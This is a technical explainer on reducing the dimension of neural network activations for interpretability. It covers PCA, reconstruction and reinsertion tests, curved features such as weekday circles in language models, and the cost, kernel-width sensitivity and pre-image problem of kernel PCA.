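# Non-linear dimensionality reduction of neural network activations: cost, inverse transforms and sensitivity to settings

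## What it means to reduce the dimension of activations

Dimensionality reduction replaces long lists of numbers with much shorter ones while keeping most of what distinguishes the lists from each other. Statisticians have used it for more than a century. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, apply it to activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They hope to find a few coordinates that a person can inspect and that describe most of what a part of the network does.

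A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is its *activation vector*, and d is the length of that list. If the d numbers are treated as coordinates, each input becomes a point in a d-dimensional space. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) covers ten language models, with d ranging from 512 in the smallest to 8,192 in the largest. Two mid-sized models, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B, both have a d of 4,096. People can't view such a space directly, and a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated things.

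### Taking a sample

To study a layer, a researcher runs many inputs through the network, records one vector from that layer for each input, and stacks the N vectors into a matrix with N rows and d columns. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, did this with one million photographs for InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Each layer they studied produces a vector at every position of a grid laid over the image. They kept one vector per image, from a random position away from the border, because keeping all of them would have taken too much memory and keeping only the middle one would have favoured whatever photographers put in the middle of a picture. They thought a much smaller N would probably have worked as well.

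Language models process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector per token, which each layer adds to. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. They commonly save the vector of every token, as Delisle and Tan did when they collected five million vectors from Wikipedia articles. Vectors from neighbouring tokens in an article resemble each other more than vectors from unrelated texts do, so these five million contain less information than five million independent draws would.

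### Principal component analysis

The reference method is principal component analysis (PCA). It starts by computing the mean μ of the N vectors and subtracting it from each. It then forms the covariance matrix, a d × d table in which the entry at row i and column j measures how far the i-th and j-th numbers rise and fall together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions at right angles to one another along which the data vary without correlation, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the data along it. PCA keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, as the columns of a matrix V. The *transform*, which takes an activation vector x to its k reduced coordinates z, is

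z = Vᵀ(x − μ),

and the *inverse transform*, which takes reduced coordinates back to a full activation vector, is

x̂ = μ + Vz.

Take a layer with only two numbers (d = 2) and a sample of four vectors: (7, 6), (5, 8), (1, 4) and (3, 2). Their mean is (4, 5). Averaging the products of the centred values gives a covariance matrix with 5 in both diagonal places and 3 in both others. Its eigenvectors are the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 8, and the direction across it, (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2. With k = 1, PCA keeps the diagonal:

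| x | x − μ | z | x̂ | squared distance from x to x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 6) | (3, 1) | 2.83 | (6, 7) | 2 |
| (5, 8) | (1, 3) | 2.83 | (6, 7) | 2 |
| (1, 4) | (−3, −1) | −2.83 | (2, 3) | 2 |
| (3, 2) | (−1, −3) | −2.83 | (2, 3) | 2 |

The single coordinate separates the first two vectors from the last two, but it gives both vectors in each pair the same value because they differ only in the direction perpendicular to the diagonal. The average squared error is 2, which is the eigenvalue of the direction that PCA dropped. In general, the average squared error of PCA is the sum of the eigenvalues left out. The total variance is 8 + 2 = 10, so one coordinate "explains" 80% of it.

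Gedon, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invertible Kernel PCA with Random Fourier Features* that no pair of matrices, one to compress the vectors and one to reconstruct them, gives a lower average reconstruction error than PCA. They also stress that PCA doesn't require learning a separate inverse transform, since the transpose of the compression matrix reconstructs the vectors.

### What an interpreter needs from a method

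PCA is a useful yardstick because it meets three practical demands that non-linear methods have trouble meeting together.

One issue is scale. This report's standard case is N = 1,000,000 vectors of d = 4,096 numbers each. Dey and colleagues used a sample of one million, and Delisle and Tan also fitted PCA on a million vectors. In the usual 32-bit format, at four bytes per number, this matrix takes 16 GB, which is awkward but not prohibitive. PCA doesn't need the whole matrix in memory at once. A program can load a batch of vectors, add them to a running sum, add their products x xᵀ to a second running sum, and discard the batch. The covariance matrix is then the average of x xᵀ minus μμᵀ. It has 4,096 × 4,096 entries and takes 67 MB, whatever N is. For a million vectors, the calculation requires roughly 17 trillion multiplications, which a current graphics processor can do in seconds. Subtracting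 two large and nearly equal quantities can lose precision when some activations are huge, so careful users keep the sums in 64-bit numbers, which doubles the memory they take.

The formula for z also applies to activation vectors that were not used in the fitting. A method that can map new vectors in this way has an *out-of-sample transform*. Without one, a researcher who has mapped a million vectors cannot add another to the map.

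The most direct way to find out what a reduced coordinate represents is to vary it and see what changes, which requires an inverse transform from reduced coordinates back to activations. Dey and colleagues took 32 evenly spaced values between the smallest and largest they had observed on a coordinate and used the inverse transform to turn each into a full activation vector. For each vector, they then adjusted an artificial image step by step until the layer's activations across the image pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector. For one first-layer coordinate, found with independent component analysis (a linear relative of PCA), the resulting images showed vertical edges packed more and more closely. A person still has to recognise the pattern. Dey and colleagues estimate that this takes about two minutes per coordinate, and they warn that it is easy to see what one expects to see.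 Without an inverse, one can still sort the sampled inputs by their coordinate and look at them, but inputs that differ in one coordinate usually differ in many other ways too. One also cannot put an edited reduced vector back into the network.

Finally, the result should not depend on arbitrary settings. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that the user chooses before fitting. Dey and colleagues left out reduction methods based on deep learning because they wanted a method insensitive to hyperparameters. PCA has one hyperparameter, k, which is harmless because raising it from 2 to 10 adds eight coordinates without changing the first two. Two people who run PCA on the same matrix get the same answer, apart from the sign of each coordinate and the rare case of tied eigenvalues.

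The result of PCA also depends on which activations go into the matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector at the first position of a text is far larger than the others, and Delisle and Tan found that leaving out this position cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. PCA does not correct for this, so the user has to decide whether to include the first token. Users of non-linear methods face the same decision, in addition to choosing the method's settings.

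### Reconstruction error and the reinsertion test

The *reconstruction error* is the distance between an activation vector and the vector recovered by applying the transform and then its inverse. To compare layers and models, researchers usually divide the summed squared error by the summed squared distance of the vectors from their mean, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained. In the example above, this fraction is 2/10, or 20%.

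This number describes only the vectors, but an interpreter also needs to know how the reconstruction affects the network. The *reinsertion test* runs the network on ordinary inputs, replaces the activation at the chosen layer with its reconstruction, runs the later layers on the reconstruction, and measures how much the output worsens. For a language model, the measure is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, in units called nats. A rise of 0.1 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability, on a geometric average.

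Some researchers rescale the rise in loss. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a score that is 1 when the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged and 0 when it does no better than replacing every activation with the mean vector. Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats in the untouched network, 8.0 with the mean vector and 3.5 with the reconstruction. The score is then (8.0 − 3.5)/(8.0 − 3.0) = 0.9. It is this high mainly because the mean vector is such a poor substitute, and a rise of 0.5 nats is a large loss of quality for a language model. The raw rise in loss is therefore worth reporting alongside the score.

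A small reconstruction error does not guarantee a small effect in this test. The simplest reason is that squared error weights each direction by how much the data vary along it, but the later layers may depend heavily on a direction along which the data barely vary. Delisle and Tan flattened one direction at a time in running models by setting the coordinate along it to its mean. In GPT-2, the first component accounts for about 97% of the variance, so the second can account for at most about 3%. Yet flattening the second raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.22, while flattening a random direction raised it by about 0.01. In Gemma-2-9B, flattening the second component slightly lowered the loss.

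A few directions with very large variance also distort the average. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B. An SAE approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The reconstructions explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along the first component, and the SAEs missed 33% of the rest. If the first component holds a share w of the variance and an SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, the share of the remaining variance that the SAE misses is about 1/(1 − w) times the share it misses overall, a factor of roughly 890 for this model. Averaging across tokens causes the same problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the huge vectors at the first position of a text are the easiest to reconstruct relative to their size, but at the layers where they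 are huge, replacing them with their reconstructions does more damage than doing so at other positions.

PCA can keep most of the variance in a set of vectors and still lose information that matters. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies input vectors optimised so that Llama-3.1-8B reproduces a given text from them. These are not layer activations, but the arithmetic is the same. About 83 components explain 99% of their variance, but near-perfect reproduction of the text takes substantially more. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) uses 512-dimensional vectors from the language model T5. Shuffling the words of a text lowered the cosine similarity between the averaged full vectors and the originals to 0.78. After PCA reduced the vectors to 32 coordinates, the same shuffling lowered it only to 0.97, because most of the trace of word order had been lost.

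Reconstruction errors of the same length can disturb a model by different amounts. Interpretability researchers were initially puzzled that SAE reconstructions disturb GPT-2 far more than random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed this on about two million tokens. They then replaced the uniformly random directions with differences between two other activation vectors, either real ones or artificial ones with the same covariance. The gap mostly closed, though by an amount that varied between layers. A plausible explanation is that a uniformly random step lies mostly in directions that activations seldom take and to which later layers hardly react, while reconstruction errors lie in directions where activations do vary. Either way, judging whether a reconstruction error is small also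 requires reinserting the reconstruction into the model and measuring the effect.

### What "non-linear" buys

Reconstructions from k PCA coordinates always lie in a flat space, such as a line, a plane, or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Activation vectors may instead lie near a *manifold*, a curved surface of low dimension. The simplest example is a circle. Suppose a layer with two numbers represents the hour on a clock face, so that its activation vector is (cos θ, sin θ) for an angle θ, with all angles equally common. The mean is (0, 0), and the variance is ½ in every direction, so PCA's choice of first axis is arbitrary and any axis explains half the variance. If PCA keeps only the horizontal axis, it reconstructs the vectors for twelve o'clock and six o'clock, (0, 1) and (0, −1), as (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which no input produces. Varying the horizontal coordinate from −1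 to 1 gives activation vectors that lie on the circle only at the two ends, so the vectors in between never occur.

For two-dimensional activations spread around the unit circle, PCA needs both coordinates to reconstruct every vector, so it doesn't reduce the dimension. A non-linear method can store only the angle θ, because (cos θ, sin θ) recovers each vector exactly.

Describing a curve by one angle saves more coordinates when the curve bends through more dimensions. If the activation vector is (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 50θ, sin 50θ), it still depends on one angle, but its variance spreads evenly over 100 directions, and each principal component explains 1% of it. A researcher who saw only these equal eigenvalues might conclude that the layer represents a hundred independent things.

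The angle jumps from 360° back to 0° somewhere on the circle, so two nearly identical activation vectors can get very different coordinates. Any single coordinate that gives every point on the circle a different value must have such a jump. The angle can be computed for any point except the centre, but it doesn't record the point's distance from the centre, so the inverse is exact here only because the radius is known to be 1. With real activations, the shape of the manifold isn't known beforehand, and the method has to estimate it from the sample. This usually requires the user to choose how close two vectors must be to count as neighbours on the same stretch of the curve. If that distance is too small, the circle breaks into fragments, and if it is too large, points on opposite sides of the circle become neighbours.

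## What linear methods find in a million activations, and what they miss

PCA can't follow a curve, but it still finds useful coordinates if the activations spread out along roughly straight directions. This is easy to check in image generators, because they turn an edited vector directly into a picture. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) ran PCA on a million vectors from each of several generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into realistic images.

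### Steering an image generator

In StyleGAN, a small eight-layer network converts a random vector z (the latent vector) into a second vector w, which then controls every layer of the part that draws the image. In the face model that Härkönen and colleagues analysed most closely, w has 512 numbers. They sampled a million values of w, fitted PCA, and edited images by computing

w′ = w + Vx,

where V holds the principal directions and each entry of x works as a slider that starts at zero. They used incremental PCA, which updates the components one batch at a time, and the whole computation took about two minutes on a high-end desktop computer.

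BigGAN, another generator, took about an hour and a half. It has no w, and its random vectors z vary equally in every direction, so PCA on z itself would find nothing. Härkönen and colleagues instead fitted PCA to the activations of the first linear layer. They then needed to carry the directions back to z, and did so by drawing a fresh sample of latent vectors and solving a least-squares problem:

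U = argmin Σⱼ ‖U xⱼ − zⱼ‖².

Here xⱼ holds the PCA coordinates of the activation that the latent vector zⱼ produces. Because PCA coordinates are uncorrelated, column k of U is the sum of the latent vectors, each multiplied by its k-th coordinate, divided by the sum of the squared k-th coordinates. The column therefore points away from latent vectors with a low k-th coordinate and towards those with a high one. To edit an image, the user replaces z with z + Ux.

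This regression can only produce straight directions in the latent space. That loses little at BigGAN's first linear layer, where the activations are a linear function of z once the image class is fixed. Deeper in the network the relation is non-linear, and the regression would return only its average slope. Härkönen and colleagues got more useful controls from the first linear layer than from later ones. In StyleGAN, where no regression was involved, PCA on w also worked better than PCA on a later layer. Activations that become more curved with depth would produce this pattern, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

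In the face model, the first principal component mostly changes apparent gender, and the second mixes gender with head rotation. In all the models Härkönen and colleagues examined, roughly the first 20 components change layout and viewpoint, while later ones change details and overall appearance. Random directions don't separate these effects, since nearly all of them include some movement. In BigGAN, PCA also found a zoom and a sideways shift that look much like the controls other researchers had obtained by specifying those transformations in advance. Härkönen's team judged all of this by looking at the images.

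PCA reduced the dimension less than these examples suggest. The first 100 of the 512 components hold 85% of the variance of w, the first 200 hold 92.5%, and the first 400 hold 98.5%. The first 100 are enough to reproduce nearly all the visible features of a face, but labeling 100 sliders is still a lot of work.

#### Why a straight method worked so well

Uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other, as the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a circle do. To test for this, Härkönen and colleagues drew another million values of w and estimated the mutual information between pairs of principal coordinates, which is the number of bits of information one coordinate gives about the other. They sorted each coordinate's values into 1,000 bins. Each coordinate carried between 6.9 and 8.7 bits, but no pair shared more than 0.3 bits. For points spread evenly around a circle, the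 same calculation gives more than 7 bits.

The histogram of each coordinate also had a single peak and looked close to a bell curve. The vectors w therefore form something like a stretched ball, and PCA describes that shape about as well as any method could. There was little sign of curvature for a non-linear method to exploit, although a test of pairs can miss a dependence that appears only among three or more coordinates.

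But the generator that turns w into an image is not linear, which limits the sliders. Moving more than about two standard deviations along any of the first ten or so components makes the image unrealistic, while a later component for the roundness of the face can be moved about twenty. The same step can also affect faces differently. A "beard" edit, for example, changes only male faces, which Härkönen and colleagues attribute to biases in the training data. They found that applying a component to only some layers often gave cleaner control. The second component that PCA found produced a relatively pure head rotation when they restricted it to the first three layers, but a person had to work out which layers to use.

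### Four methods on a problem with a known answer

Nobody knows which coordinates a method ought to find in a real network, so the 2020 paper by Dey and colleagues on tuning dimensions began with an artificial layer. A tuning dimension, a term from neuroscience, is a property of a stimulus that accounts for much of the variation in how a group of neurons responds. The layer was a bank of Gabor filters, each of which responds most strongly to stripes of a particular kind. Three factors, including the angle of the stripes, determined the responses, so a successful method should have returned three coordinates that matched those factors.

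Dey and colleagues tried four methods:

| Method | How it chooses coordinates | Factors recovered |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | perpendicular directions of greatest variance | missed the angle |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | directions whose coordinates are as independent as possible | all three |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | patterns that add up to each vector in amounts that are never negative | none |
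| Locally linear embedding (LLE) | positions that preserve each point's relation to its neighbours | none |

PCA may fail on the angle because the activations trace a closed loop. If the filters cover all angles evenly, the strongest response moves from one filter to the next as the stripes turn, and returns to the first filter after 180°. PCA on such a loop produces pairs of components with equal variance, which behave like the cosine and sine of twice the angle. Each component rises and falls as the stripes turn, so neither member of a pair gives the angle by itself.

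ICA is linear too, so it couldn't have unrolled the loop either. Its advantage is that it doesn't use variance to choose directions, and the directions don't have to be perpendicular in the original space. It can therefore separate two factors with the same variance if their coordinates have different enough distributions. This only works when the distributions aren't bell-shaped. In a perfectly bell-shaped cloud, once the user has rescaled every direction to the same variance, any perpendicular axes give equally independent coordinates, so ICA has no basis for choosing among them. ICA would have little to improve on vectors like StyleGAN2's w, where the principal coordinates are already nearly independent and bell-shaped.

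LLE was the only one of the four methods that could in principle follow a curve. It first writes each activation vector as a weighted average of its nearest neighbours, then looks for a shorter list of coordinates for each vector so that the same weights still approximately reconstruct it from its neighbours. This can flatten out the bends in a smooth, densely sampled surface, but LLE recovered none of the factors in this comparison. The user has to choose the number of neighbours, and a different choice might have done better, so a single failure on an artificial problem isn't strong evidence against LLE. It does show that a method that can represent curves may still fail to find the coordinates that generated the data. The comparison did not test deep methods such as beta-VAE and GIN.

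The same framework identified tuning dimensions in the first two layers of InceptionV1. *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* (Dey, 2021) is a thesis that combines this work with a later study. It describes a simpler and much improved way of making the images, which allowed the later study to cover every layer of a network.

### Components against neurons in AlexNet

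That study, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), compares principal components with individual neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier. A neuron here is one of the d numbers in an activation vector, and many researchers explain a network by describing its neurons one at a time. Dey and colleagues wanted explanations to be complete, meaning they accurately reflect what the network does, and interpretable, meaning people can understand them.

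As in the earlier study, they sampled one activation vector per image, fitted PCA and took a series of points along each component. For each point, they looked for image patches whose activations lay closest to it, rather than adjusting an artificial image to match it. A row of patches shows how the input changes along the component. They made rows for neurons in the same way.

To explain 80% of the variance in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, Dey and colleagues needed either 42 principal components or 2,782 of the layer's 4,096 neurons (about 1% and 68% of the total). PCA can never need more components than neurons to explain the same variance, so only the size of the gap is informative. This gap shows that large groups of neurons rise and fall together. If the neurons had varied independently, PCA would have returned the neurons themselves and there would have been no gap.

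Dey and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions by removing components one after another and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy fell. In most layers, accuracy fell further when they removed the highest-variance components than when they removed the same number of high-variance neurons. This is better evidence than the variance alone, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because removing 42 components from the first fully connected layer takes away 80% of the variance, while removing 42 neurons takes away far less. Removing equal amounts of variance would be a better test of whether components are the natural units of the layer.

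Twenty-two people saw each row of images in two versions, one in the right order and one shuffled, and chose the one that seemed to change coherently from left to right. Someone who saw no pattern would be right half the time. On average, people did better with components than with neurons in every layer, most clearly in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones. The test checks that something changes smoothly along the row. A participant could pass without being able to say what changes, and a component that altered colour and shape together could also pass.

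Earlier work was less favourable to PCA. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls the lack of human interpretability a major bottleneck for principal components. It also proves that they give the most complete explanation under strict conditions, including that the later layers preserve distances between activations, but notes that these conditions may well not hold. The 2025 user study doesn't contradict the complaint about interpretability, because a component can be easier to follow than a neuron and still be hard to name.

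*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) had given a reason to prefer neurons. It counts how many distinct visual concepts match individual units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, then rotates the axes at random and counts again. Fewer concepts match as the rotation increases, so neurons in that layer align better with nameable concepts than arbitrary directions do. Both results can hold, because principal components are not arbitrary directions.

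The figure of 42 components also may not generalise. *NISP* (2017), a paper on removing unneeded neurons from networks, applied PCA to AlexNet's last layer before classification and needed 2,234 of 4,096 components to reach 95% of the variance. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because *NISP* used a different layer and a stricter threshold. But a researcher who stops at 80% may be leaving out many small components that matter to the network.

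Dey and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that PCA gives a linear view of non-linear activation manifolds. They consider PCA far from the ideal decomposition and suggest sparse autoencoders as a successor that can handle large samples.

### Curved features in language models

None of the results above shows a curve in a trained network. The best-known example of one comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), by Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues. They looked for features that cannot be split into simpler one-dimensional ones. By their definition, a feature with several dimensions is reducible if some choice of axes divides it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its horizontal and vertical coordinates constrain each other, and both are nonzero at most points.

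To find such features, Engels and colleagues took sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped the directions in their dictionaries by similarity. They rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the result with PCA. In one group the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, and the months formed another circle. Engels and colleagues also gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as finding the day two days after Monday, and altered the activations within the plane of the circle. The resulting changes in the models' answers indicated that the models were using the circle to compute them.

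PCA displayed these circles perfectly well once the other features were out of the way. On an ordinary sample it would almost certainly have missed them, because weekdays are rare. Suppose that one token in 2,000 names a day of the week, and that the radius of the circle is a fifth of the typical distance between an activation vector and the mean. Each of the circle's two directions then contributes

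(1/2,000) × (1/5)² × (1/2) = 1/100,000

of the total variance, or 0.001%. In a layer with d = 4,096, the average direction holds 0.024%. The plane of the circle would sink far down the list of components, probably mixed with many other rare features.

PCA misses features that appear in few of the million vectors. Even when it finds the right plane, it uses two coordinates to describe a single angle. A non-linear method directly addresses only the second problem. When fitted to the whole sample, it may also miss the weekdays unless the researcher first selects the relevant tokens or uses a tool like the sparse autoencoder to separate them.

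Seven days are also thin evidence for a continuous curve, since a network that stored seven separate points would produce much the same picture. Numbers provide a longer series. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent a whole number a approximately as a linear function of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

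This is a helix generalised to several circles. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, while the others are sines and cosines that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. Interventions on the models supported the view that they use this shape to add. Describing it takes nine linear coordinates, or eight in practice, because the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number. A single curved coordinate, the number itself, could replace them all.

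*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a curve of this kind in a larger production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break lines in fixed-width text, the model tracks the number of characters in the current line, and its activations for successive counts lie along a curve that winds through a space of about six dimensions.

All these examples involve quantities with an obvious order, which makes a curve easy to recognise. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle with an automatic search, but a person still had to see that the points ran from Monday to Sunday. If a concept has no familiar order, a researcher might miss the curve even in a plot of the right plane. It is also unclear how much of an ordinary layer consists of features like the weekday circle.

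## Kernel PCA

Kernel PCA uses a fixed rule φ to turn each activation vector x into a longer list φ(x) of non-linear functions of its coordinates, then applies ordinary PCA to find the directions in which these lists vary most. A straight direction in the space of lists corresponds to a curved function of the original activations, so the method can pick up structure that PCA misses. Schölkopf, Smola and Müller introduced it in 1997. Like PCA, it has a formula for projecting new vectors and gives the same answer on every run. But the computation it needs grows at least with the square of the number of activation vectors, N, and it has no built-in inverse transform.

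### The kernel trick

For a layer with two activations, φ(x) could be (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). The first and last entries sum to the squared distance from the origin, so a linear direction in this space can separate a small circle centred on the origin from a larger one around it. With d = 4,096, there are about 8.4 million products of two coordinates, too many to handle for every vector.

PCA can run on inner products alone, and these have a shortcut:

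φ(x)·φ(y) = x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂² = (x·y)².

A *kernel* is a function κ(x, y) that gives the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) directly, and using it in place of the long lists is the *kernel trick*. With d = 4,096, the trick replaces some 8.4 million multiplications with 4,097. Common choices are the polynomial kernel (x·y + c)ᵖ and the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²). The Gaussian kernel, whose lists would be infinitely long, is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ.

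The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute κ for every pair of sampled vectors and store the results in an N × N matrix K.
2. Centre K, which has the same effect as subtracting the mean from every φ(x). From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole matrix.
3. Find the k eigenvectors a₁, …, aₖ of the centred matrix with the largest eigenvalues, and scale each so that its squared length is 1/λ, where λ is its eigenvalue.
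4. To transform a vector x, evaluate the kernel between x and all N sampled vectors, centre these N numbers in the same way, and compute zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ κ(x, xᵢ).

Kernel PCA reproduces PCA when the kernel is the plain inner product. For the four vectors (7, 6), (5, 8), (1, 4) and (3, 2), the first row of the centred kernel matrix is (10, 6, −10, −6), the largest eigenvalue is 32, and the first coordinates are 2.83, 2.83, −2.83 and −2.83, as before.

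Kernel PCA describes a circle using sines and cosines of the angle θ around it, rather than θ itself. If the sampled points are evenly spaced around the circle, the Gaussian kernel between two points depends only on the angle between them, so the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix are sines and cosines. The first two coordinates are multiples of cos θ and sin θ, as in PCA, and the next two are multiples of cos 2θ and sin 2θ. Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues encountered this in *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces* (1998) with points around the outline of a square. They needed four kernel PCA coordinates to describe the outline, while the other non-linear methods they tried needed one.

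Kernel PCA is better than PCA at separating groups that no straight line can divide. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, sampled 750 noisy points from two circles with the same centre and radii of 1.0 and 0.3. PCA left one circle inside the other, but a straight line could divide them after kernel PCA with γ = 10.

### The cost of a million vectors

For N = 1,000,000, the matrix K has 10¹² entries and takes 4 TB in 32-bit numbers, while PCA's covariance matrix takes 67 MB. A graphics processor with 200 GB of memory could hold K for about 220,000 vectors, with no room for anything else.

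The arithmetic is heavy but less of an obstacle. Filling K with d = 4,096 takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, roughly 240 times as many as PCA's covariance matrix, so it takes minutes instead of seconds. Finding all million eigenvectors would take on the order of N³ = 10¹⁸ operations, but only the top few dozen are needed. Iterative methods find these by repeatedly multiplying K by a small set of vectors, with 10¹² multiplications per vector each time. A program can avoid storing K by recomputing its entries on every pass, but this repeats the filling step dozens of times.

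Kampffmeyer, Løkse and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Kernelized Autoencoders*, conclude from these growth rates that kernel PCA can't be applied to large-scale problems. N'konzi and Klus, working on a laptop with 32 GB of memory, considered the exact method prohibitive even for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The kernel matrix K for those images takes 29 GB in 64-bit numbers.

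Projecting each new vector requires a million kernel evaluations, or about 4 billion multiplications, and the 16 GB sample has to stay in memory. PCA with k = 50 needs only about 200,000 multiplications and a matrix of less than 1 MB.

### Choosing the width of the kernel

The Gaussian kernel works poorly in high dimensions unless γ is in a fairly narrow range. If the 4,096 coordinates are independent and each has a variance of 1, the difference between two vectors has a variance of 2 in each coordinate, so their squared distance averages 2 × 4,096 = 8,192. If the coordinates are also normally distributed, the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(8 × 4,096) ≈ 181, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart.

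| γ | Typical entry of K off the diagonal |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻³⁵⁵⁸, which a computer stores as 0 |
| 10/d | 0.000000002 |
| 1/d | 0.135 |
| 0.1/d | 0.82 |

In this example, K is the identity matrix when γ = 1, so every direction has the same variance and the choice of top eigenvectors is arbitrary. When γ = 1/d, the off-diagonal entries cluster at e⁻² ≈ 0.135, with a standard deviation of only 0.006. The exponential is almost linear over such a narrow range, and centring removes the constant part. The centred matrix therefore has nearly the same eigenvectors as the matrix of inner products that PCA uses, and kernel PCA gives nearly the same result as PCA.

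Independent coordinates are an extreme case because they have no structure to find. Real activations are correlated, which spreads the distances out. If the variance were shared equally among 50 directions instead of 4,096, squared distances would vary by about 20% around their mean instead of 2%, and kernel values would differ more between pairs. Outliers can also distort γ, which users often set from the average squared distance. A few huge vectors, like those at the first position of a text in Llama-3.1-8B, inflate that average and make γ too small for all the other vectors.

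The sample doesn't determine the right γ. The share of variance explained can't be used to choose it, because each γ defines a different feature space with its own variance. In *A Survey*, Chang (2025) lists sensitivity to γ among kernel PCA's main limitations, along with the computation it requires and the lack of an inverse transform.

The settings in published experiments differ widely even on the same data. USPS is a set of handwritten digits with 256 pixels each:

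| Experiment on USPS | γ | Typical kernel value |
|---|---|---|
| Mika and colleagues | 0.0078 | 0.37 |
| Gedon and colleagues, standard kernel PCA | 0.005 | 0.53 |
| N'konzi and Klus | 0.0003 | 0.96 |
| Gedon and colleagues, invertible version | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

The last column assumes that all three teams scaled the pixels as Mika and colleagues did, which gives an average squared distance of 128. When typical values are as high as 0.96, the Gaussian kernel is close to linear over most of the data, so kernel PCA should find much the same coordinates as PCA.

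### The pre-image problem

Kernel PCA can rebuild a point in feature space from k reduced coordinates by adding the principal directions, weighted by those coordinates, to the mean of the φ(xᵢ). A researcher interpreting the activations needs a *pre-image*, an activation vector that φ maps to that point, but usually none exists.

With the Gaussian kernel, a reconstruction usually has no exact pre-image. Since κ(x, x) = 1, every φ(x) has length 1, so the images of all activation vectors lie on a sphere. The midpoint between two different images lies inside the sphere, so it isn't the image of any vector. Leaving out components generally moves a point off the sphere too. Mika and colleagues describe φ(x) as a function, a single bell-shaped bump centred on x, and a reconstruction as a weighted sum of up to N bumps, which is almost never a single bump. With some other kernels, a pre-image may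 exist but not be unique. The kernel (x·y)², for example, gives x and −x the same image.

#### Fixed-point iteration

Mika and colleagues settled for the vector x̂ whose image comes closest to the target point. For the Gaussian kernel, setting the gradient to zero gives an equation with x̂ on both sides, so they started from a guess and applied it repeatedly:

x̂ ← Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−γ‖x̂ − xᵢ‖²) xᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−γ‖x̂ − xᵢ‖²), with wᵢ = 1/N + Σⱼ zⱼaᵢⱼ.

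The 1/N accounts for centring, which Mika and colleagues left out of their formula for simplicity. Each step replaces the guess with a weighted average of the sampled vectors, in which nearby ones count for more. Some weights can be negative, so the denominator can come close to zero and the result can jump far away. Mika and colleagues suggest restarting from another guess when this happens. Even a stable run may stop at a local optimum that depends on the initial guess. In the example with γ = 1, a guess that isn't one of the sampled vectors will typically make every exponential round to 0, so the program divides 0 by 0. Each step takes N kernel evaluations.

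PCA reconstructed clean USPS digits better than kernel PCA when both used more than about ten components. Kernel PCA turned a particular handwritten 3 into a more typical 3. This helps remove noise, but someone interpreting a network wants to recover the vector the network computed.

#### Learning the inverse

Bakır, Weston and Schölkopf proposed in 2004 to learn the way back from examples, and the Python library scikit-learn uses their method. Transforming the sample gives N pairs of a reduced vector zᵢ and its original xᵢ. Kernel ridge regression then fits a function of the form

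x̂ = Σᵢ cᵢ κ(z, zᵢ),

choosing the vectors cᵢ to make the errors small while a penalty keeps the cᵢ from growing too large. This needs no starting guess, but fitting it requires solving a system with a second N × N matrix.

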